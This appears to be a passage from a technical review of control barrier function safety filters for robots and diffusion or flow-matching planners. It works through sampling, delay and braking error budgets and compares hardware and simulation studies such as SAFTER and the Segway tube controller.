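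Some planners can avoid the integrator. In *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning*, Mazouz, Ho and colleagues (2026) plan for robots with linear dynamics and noise, where the uncertainty grows continuously between measurements and drops at each one. Suppose a measurement leaves a standard deviation of 2 cm, and noise adds 10 cm per square root of a second. After a quarter of a second without a measurement, the deviation is 5.4 cm, but a planner that checks for collisions only just after each measurement uses the 2 cm figure. Mazouz and colleagues propagate the uncertainty with differential equations and check whole segments of the path with barrier functions. Their planner succeeded in narrow passages where discrete-time versions failed because of unsafe behaviour between samples. The check runs at closely spaced points, so it still needs a fine enough grid.

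### Barriers inside generative policies

Diffusion and flow-matching policies run their own numerical integration. The program starts with a list of random waypoints and moves them along a learned velocity field v, over an artificial time s from 0 to 1, to form a path. Each integration step requires at least one run of the network, so designers want as few steps as possible.

Because a program can add any correction to v, the waypoints behave like the point in the disk whose velocity the controller commands directly. A barrier QP can push each one out of an obstacle. Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, split the work in two. A prediction phase, typically a single Euler step, produces a rough path with no constraints. A correction phase then refines it and enforces

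h' ≥ −κ sign(h − δ)|h − δ|^ρ, with 0 < ρ < 1,

where κ is a gain and δ a small positive margin. They leave the first phase alone because constraining every intermediate sample can trap some waypoints at an obstacle's edge, which leaves a safe path with a hole in it. Their theorem states that the continuous flow brings every waypoint to h ≥ δ in finite time and keeps it there. For a waypoint at h = −0.1 with δ = 0.01, ρ = ½ and κ = 1, the time is 0.66 after an initial period of relaxation. In mazes, locomotion and manipulation, SafeFlowMatcher produced faster, smoother and safer paths than earlier diffusion and flow-matching planners.

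The program approximates the continuous flow with finitely many correction steps, and δ has to cover the resulting error. For a straight constraint and ρ = ½, this error is easy to calculate. If d = h − δ is positive, one step of length Δs can lower it to d − κΔs√d, whose minimum is −(κΔs)²/4. With κ = 1 and ten correction steps, h can fall 0.0025 below δ. A δ of 0.01 covers this easily and is just large enough for five steps. With two steps, h can fall 0.0625 below δ, and a waypoint can end up inside the obstacle although the continuous flow never enters it.

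*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) proves its theorem directly for the stepped process. This is the right choice for a sampler, because its steps do not approximate any physical motion and only the final output matters. The method enlarges the safe set at the start until it contains the random initial sample, then shrinks it to its true size by the last step. If the barrier satisfies the discrete-time condition at every step, the final sample is safe for any number of steps. The program also has access to each random number before it chooses its correction, which no controller of a physical machine does.

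The argument is weakest in the step from theorem to algorithm. To keep the QP convex, the program replaces h(next) with its tangent, as the ordinary filter does. For a deterministic sampler, the error per step is proportional to Δt², so the total error shrinks as the steps get shorter. For a sampler that adds noise, each step moves the sample by about √Δt, so the error per step is proportional to Δt. Since the number of steps grows as 1/Δt, a simple sum of these errors does not shrink. Gadginmath and colleagues give no bound on the accumulated violation.

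All their final samples satisfied the constraints, but their measurements are less reassuring about the margin for error. An image model had to reproduce a given window in a fixed patch of a bedroom picture. It did so with both 200 and 50 steps, though the rest of the picture was visibly worse with 50. At 200 steps, the largest single-step error in h was between 5.8 and 22.7, depending on how fast the safe set shrank, while the final tolerance for each pixel was 0.005. The large errors presumably occur while the set is still wide, so the last few steps decide the outcome. In those steps, h falls below its tangent by the square of the change in the pixel's colour, so a last step that changes a pixel by more than about 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1, can break the constraint. Using fewer steps makes each one larger, and the experiments do not show how far below 50 steps the method would hold.

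A machine still has to turn a safe list of waypoints or actions into motion. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the machine's dynamics during sampling by using a predictive controller after every denoising step to replace the proposed trajectory with a nearby one that satisfies the dynamics and a discrete-time barrier condition. Because this projection is always the last operation, safety depends less on the number of denoising steps. Sayar, Daş and colleagues tested the method on a Franka robot arm in four simulated scenarios and on the physical arm, where it improved safety and success rates over earlier planners.

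The barrier certifies safety only at the sampling instants. When the exact motion between samples is unavailable, the model approximates it with an Euler step, so its predictions drift from the physical motion. For an arm accelerating at 2 m/s², an Euler plan with 50 ms steps has a 5 cm error in the hand's position after one second. Because the controller replans after each action, only the first step's 2.5 mm error affects the robot's motion before a new measurement arrives. However, the later part of the plan, which is meant to show that the arm can still avoid the obstacle, has errors of up to 5 cm.

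## How large the gap is in running systems

On a running machine, held inputs, delay, weak actuators and model error all act at once, and an experiment usually measures only their combined failure rate. It helps to first work out how much each could contribute on its own.

### An error budget for a braking robot

Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s towards an obstacle, and its filter is designed for braking at 4 m/s². Stopping takes v²/(2a) = 0.5 m. If the filter runs every 100 ms and the last safe moment to brake falls just after an update, the robot travels up to 0.2 m further before the next one. A delay of 43 ms, the computing time of Tabbara and colleagues' language-conditioned filter in its fast mode, adds 0.086 m. If the floor allows braking at only 3 m/s², the stop takes another 0.167 m. In the worst case the robot needs 0.95 m, almost twice the 0.5 m in the filter's design.

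| Speed | Stop at 4 m/s² | 100 ms hold | 43 ms delay | Braking at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.10 m | 0.04 m | 0.04 m | 0.31 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 0.09 m | 0.17 m | 0.95 m |
| 4 m/s | 2.00 m | 0.40 m | 0.17 m | 0.67 m | 3.24 m |

The distance lost to the hold and the delay grows in proportion to speed, whereas the braking error grows with the square of the speed. The braking error exceeds the distance lost to the hold above 2.4 m/s with a 100 ms hold, and above about 0.5 m/s with a 20 ms hold. At 2 m/s, raising the filter's rate from 10 Hz to 1 kHz would cut the distance lost to the hold from 20 cm to 2 mm and leave the other 25 cm unchanged.

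The sampling margins from the theory cover only the effect of holding the control constant between samples. For the barrier h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle, Prebet and Platzer's timed car model gives the exact reserve. At T = 0.1 s and a speed of 2 m/s, it is 0.2 m if the robot may at most keep its speed and 0.44 m if it may accelerate at 4 m/s². The second-derivative margin of Breeden and colleagues comes close to this. With −h'' at most 8 m/s² and c = 1, the filter lets the robot keep its speed where h is at least 0.24 m and accelerate fully where h is at least 0.44 m. This margin excludes only a strip 4 cm wide, where the tightened program has no solution and the filter has to fall back on full braking. The linear margin excludes at least K_h V T = 0.5 m for speeds up to 2 m/s, so the robot could never park within half a metre of a wall.

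Delay and weak brakes need separate allowances. To compensate for the delay, a predictor makes the filter brake 8.6 cm earlier, and an unpredicted acceleration of up to 1 m/s² adds a position error of up to about 1 mm. For weak brakes, the designer has to assume a deceleration of 3 m/s² from the start, which adds 17 cm to the planned stopping distance at 2 m/s, even on floors that allow 4 m/s².

### A quadruped with a 10 Hz filter

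*SAFTER*, from October 2026, combines a continuous-time theorem with a slow digital filter and tests the combination on a real Unitree Go2 quadruped. A network outputs forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second, based on 120 lidar ranges and the direction of the goal. The filter corrects these speeds, and a frozen walking policy carries out the corrected commands at 50 Hz.

The filter models the robot as an ellipse moving on a flat floor, with a speed that follows the command with a time constant of 0.125 s. At each update, it predicts the robot's motion if the commanded speeds decayed to zero. It checks this stop against all 120 lidar points at 20 instants over four seconds, which gives 2,400 conditions. Another condition requires the stop to end with extra clearance. A smooth approximation of the minimum combines all the conditions into one barrier function, and a formula gives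 the smallest correction.

The theorem guarantees that the modelled robot never touches a scanned obstacle and that the stopping manoeuvre stays available, provided that the merged barrier starts nonnegative, some input always satisfies the barrier's condition, and the filter enforces that condition continuously. *SAFTER* acknowledges that its program works differently. The program holds each corrected input for 100 ms, then clips the resulting command to the speed limits, which may break the condition. It checks the simulated stop only every 0.2 s. The theorem also leaves out the walking policy's tracking errors, hidden or moving obstacles, and lidar noise.

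The simulated tests used the training maps and three new ones. The low-shift map adds obstacles and swaps start and goal, the medium-shift map narrows the passages, and the high-shift map has tighter gaps and obstacles of new shapes and sizes. The real-world tests had 30 trials on each of two layouts. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal with each method's filter on. SEA-Nav is a lidar navigation policy for quadrupeds.

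| Method | Training maps | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift | Real map 1 | Real map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFTER* | 99.7 | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Same barrier, solved as a QP | – | 99.4 | 75.0 | 67.4 | – | – |
| Filter that checks the current state | 90.1 | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| CBF-RL | 84.8 | 61.2 | 46.2 | 31.0 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| SEA-Nav | 91.2 | 93.8 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
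| Reinforcement learning without a filter | – | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The filter ran at 10 Hz both in simulation and on the real layouts, so the rate alone does not explain the drop in success from 99.7% to about 75%. Changing only the map in simulation lowered success from 99.7% to 61.4%. The real layouts also changed the map, and they added real lidar noise, a state estimator and a walking policy on a real floor. The experiment does not separate the effects of these changes from one another or from that of the hold.

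The real-world success rates come from only 30 trials each, with 22 and 23 successes, so the true rates could plausibly lie anywhere between about 55% and 90%. The hardware results also don't separate collisions from timeouts. On the first map, the lead over CBF-RL is three trials, which chance could explain. On the second, 23 successes against 5 for the next best method is a real difference. The filter that checks only the current state ran at the same 10 Hz, so what a filter checks mattered a great deal on that map.

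The error budget suggests that the hold does little harm in the simple case where the robot heads straight for an obstacle it can see. At the top commanded speed of 2 m/s, the filter's model of the robot stops within 0.25 m, and the filter requires 0.84 m of free floor ahead of the robot's nose at the end of the stop. The filter therefore reserves about 1.09 m, more than the 0.95 m of the worst case above.

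In narrow passages, however, the theorem does not apply at any control rate. The same condition requires about 1 m of free space on each side of the robot's centre, so no state in a corridor less than about 2 m wide satisfies it.

The filter takes 2.5 ms to compute on a desktop graphics card, compared with 31 ms for a QP that keeps all the conditions separate. At 2 m/s, the robot travels almost 6 cm in the time saved. *SAFTER* does not measure the delay from lidar scan to leg motion, which is needed for the budget.

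### A Segway with and without a correction for discretisation

*Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (Schilliger, Lew and colleagues, 2021) reports the hardware experiment closest to a direct test of the sampling correction, on a small two-wheeled robot run by a Raspberry Pi. It tries two corrections. The first uses Lipschitz constants to bound how far each term of the barrier condition can change during a hold, much like the linear margin. This kept a simulated Segway with slow dynamics safe when the filter ran fast enough. On the real Segway, the dynamics were so fast that the constants became too large and left no permitted inputs.

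The second correction uses a model of an ideal robot whose controller reacts continuously. The program applies the ordinary barrier condition to the ideal robot's state and adds a feedback term that pulls the real robot towards it. If the feedback keeps the real state within a fixed distance of the ideal one, in a region called a tube, then shrinking the safe set by the size of the tube is enough to keep the real robot safe. The feedback also needs some of the motor's voltage, so Schilliger and colleagues reserved 1.8 V of the available 5.4 V for it and computed the barrier for the remaining 3.6 V.

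In the test, the Segway had to move 0.7 m without leaving the safe set of speeds, tilts and tilt rates. A predictive controller without a barrier, which planned 50 steps ahead at 33 Hz, left the safe set. A controller with the ordinary barrier condition, which planned 15 steps ahead at 100 Hz, also left it, after its optimization problem had no solution shortly after the move began. The version with the tube used the same horizon and rate and stayed in the safe set.

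This is good evidence that the plain condition can fail on hardware at a control rate many engineers would consider fast, but weaker evidence that discretisation caused the failure. The feedback term also corrects errors in the model and has its own voltage. The plain version appears to have kept the reduced 3.6 V limit, which would have left it with a third less voltage than the version with feedback. The tube's size was guessed because the available method for computing it was too pessimistic, so the theorem does not strictly cover the robot that stayed safe. The published plots show one run of each controller.

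### Other hardware trials

Most hardware studies run at one rate and report either a success rate or a plot. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested its controller on a seven-joint arm that carried 6.8 kg and had to avoid a virtual obstacle. The controller replanned at 20 Hz, and a 1 kHz loop tracked its output. It kept the arm safe in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 3 for an ordinary predictive controller and 4 for a filter. Ten trials are too few to establish that it is safer than the filter, and the arm moved slowly on purpose, which shrinks every distance in the budget.

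*Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows that a safety filter can fail by one measure and pass by another. A quadrotor flew down a cluttered hallway at a commanded speed of 1 m/s, using a filter that merged all the obstacles into one barrier. The merged barrier dipped slightly below zero several times, which is a failure by the theorem's measure, but every original distance constraint held throughout the flight. The paper attributes the dips to model errors and to observations that change during flight.

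*FAITH* (2026) trained a humanoid to recover its balance near a protected area, or to fall away from the area if recovery is impossible. Lidar scans arrive at 10 Hz, and the network reuses each one for about five of its own 50 Hz updates, so some actions use a scan at least 80 ms old. The paper's hardware demonstrations are qualitative, and it lists the unmeasured effects of lidar noise, control latency and communication delay among its limitations.

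### Experiments that change only the rate or the delay

Almost no hardware experiment changes only the control rate or only the delay. The racing drone's filter ran only at 400 Hz, and the filter on *SAFTER*'s quadruped ran only at 10 Hz. The Segway experiments used both 33 Hz and 100 Hz, but the planning horizon changed along with the rate. *SafeMind* (2026) tests a quadruped controller at rates from 250 Hz down to 50 Hz, along with slower actuators and reduced numerical precision to imitate a microcontroller. It also separates the QP solve time from the latency of the whole pipeline, which is the figure a delay proof needs. The other controlled comparisons come from simulation.

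In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest test of delay. They trained a network as the barrier function for a quadrotor that senses its surroundings only through lidar. In simulation, a constant command accelerated the quadrotor at 2 m/s² towards pillars and walls, and without the safety filter every run ended in a collision. They ran each setting 1,000 times, with 2 cm of noise on the lidar ranges.

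| Pillars | Collisions without delay | Collisions with 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The delay at least doubled the collision rate in every setting, more than chance would explain. The collisions without delay have other causes. The trained network violated the barrier condition at 1.1% of the states in a separate test set, so it is not a valid barrier function everywhere. Collisions were less frequent when there were more pillars, perhaps because the vehicle had less room to gain speed. In flight, with the filter running at 20 Hz, the quadrotor avoided every obstacle in a corridor and in a forest where the pilot tried to crash it.

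Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese varied the lag of their filter for electricity inverters in simulations of a standard test grid with 39 connection points, to which they suddenly added 525 MW of load. The filters had to keep the frequency within 0.07 Hz of its nominal value. They did so for every time constant tested up to about 12 ms, which is less than one cycle of a 60 Hz grid. At longer lags the frequency left this range, and the violation grew with the lag. Violations began at a shorter lag in a detailed model that included the inverters' inner control loops than in a simplified model, so a designer using only the simplified model would have chosen too long a lag.

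The 12 ms threshold applies to a smooth lag in a continuous-time simulation. A hold of length T delays a slowly changing signal by T/2 on average, so a comparable sampling period would be roughly 24 ms. But Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese leave sampled implementation to future work. In another run, two inverters reached their power limits, and the frequency at one of them left its allowed range despite the filter.

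Two further simulations varied the sampling rate. Bahati and colleagues found that their corrected controller still broke the headway rule at slow sampling rates but kept to it at fast enough ones. *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024) ran learned navigation policies without any safety guarantee on a simulated Husky, a four-wheeled robot. The policies did noticeably worse at 5 Hz than at 50 Hz, probably because the wheels skid and a faster controller corrects the skid sooner. The time limit was 80 s at both rates (400 steps at 5 Hz and 4,000 at 50 Hz).

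### A learned controller whose model is exact

Simulation can also remove every gap except the network's own errors. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to plan a whole sequence of inputs at every step, as a predictive controller does. Instead of learning from examples of such a controller's plans, the training simulates the network's own plans on the known dynamics and penalises high cost and broken constraints. A filter simulates each proposed sequence and accepts it only if the predicted motion satisfies all constraints, ends in a known safe region, and has a cost little higher than that of the plan already in force. Otherwise the machine continues with the old plan, extended by one step with a simple control law.

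Without the filter, the learned controllers violated constraints in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes, depending on which of four simulated machines they controlled. With the filter, they committed no violations in 3,000 test episodes per network, and the filter still let through 97% to 99% of their proposals. Each decision took less than half a millisecond, compared with an average of 12 to 35 ms for solving the planning problem directly.

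The theorem predicts the zero, because the simulated machine was the same discrete-time model that the filter used for its predictions. The zero therefore confirms that the filter works as designed, and the 0.6% to 7.0% measures how often a well-trained network errs when nothing else goes wrong. In the same study, Clement and colleagues tested a robot arm. When they added errors of up to 1 milliradian to its measured joint positions and 1 milliradian per second to its measured joint speeds, the conventional predictive controller's success rate fell by 49 percentage points. The unfiltered network kept its 91% success rate under ten times as much noise. Clement and colleagues did not extend the filter's guarantee to noisy measurements.

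### The studies side by side

In the table, "fixed" means that the study did not compare different delays. "Continuous time" means that the safety claim rests on a barrier condition that the filter would have to enforce at every instant.

| System | Filter rate | Delay or lag | Basis of the safety claim | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing drone, hardware (Singletary and colleagues) | 400 Hz | Fixed; 0.35 ms to compute | Simulated backup manoeuvre | None |
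| Crazyflie, hardware (Brunke and colleagues) | 6 Hz | Fixed | Continuous time | Left the safe set; stayed inside after changes to the filter or the set |
| Mini-Segway, plain condition, hardware (Schilliger and colleagues) | 100 Hz | Fixed | Continuous time | No solution, left the safe set |
| Mini-Segway with tube, hardware (Schilliger and colleagues) | 100 Hz | Fixed | Held inputs, with a guessed tube size | None in the run shown |
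| Quadruped, hardware (*SAFTER*) | 10 Hz | Not measured | Continuous time, simplified model | 8 and 7 of 30 trials missed the goal |
| Robot arm, hardware (*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*) | 20 Hz | Fixed | Constraint from a safety value function | 2 of 10 trials |
| Quadrotor, hardware (Harms and colleagues) | 20 Hz | Fixed; 4.4 ms to compute | Continuous time, learned barrier | No collisions |
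| Quadrotor, simulation (Harms and colleagues) | Not stated | 0 and 100 ms | Continuous time, learned barrier | Collisions in 0.3–2.2% of runs, rising to 1.7–5.0% |
| Segway, simulation (Singletary and colleagues) | 40 and 20 Hz | 0 and 30 ms | Continuous time | Safe at 40 Hz; unsafe at 20 Hz or with the delay |
| Grid inverters, simulation (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese) | Continuous | Lag varied | Continuous time, with a bound on the effect of lag | None up to about 12 ms, then growing |
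| Husky, simulation (*Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals*) | 5 and 50 Hz | Fixed | None | More crashes at 5 Hz |
| Four machines, simulation (Clement and colleagues) | Every model step | Under 0.5 ms to compute | Discrete time, exact model | None; 0.6–7.0% of episodes without the filter |
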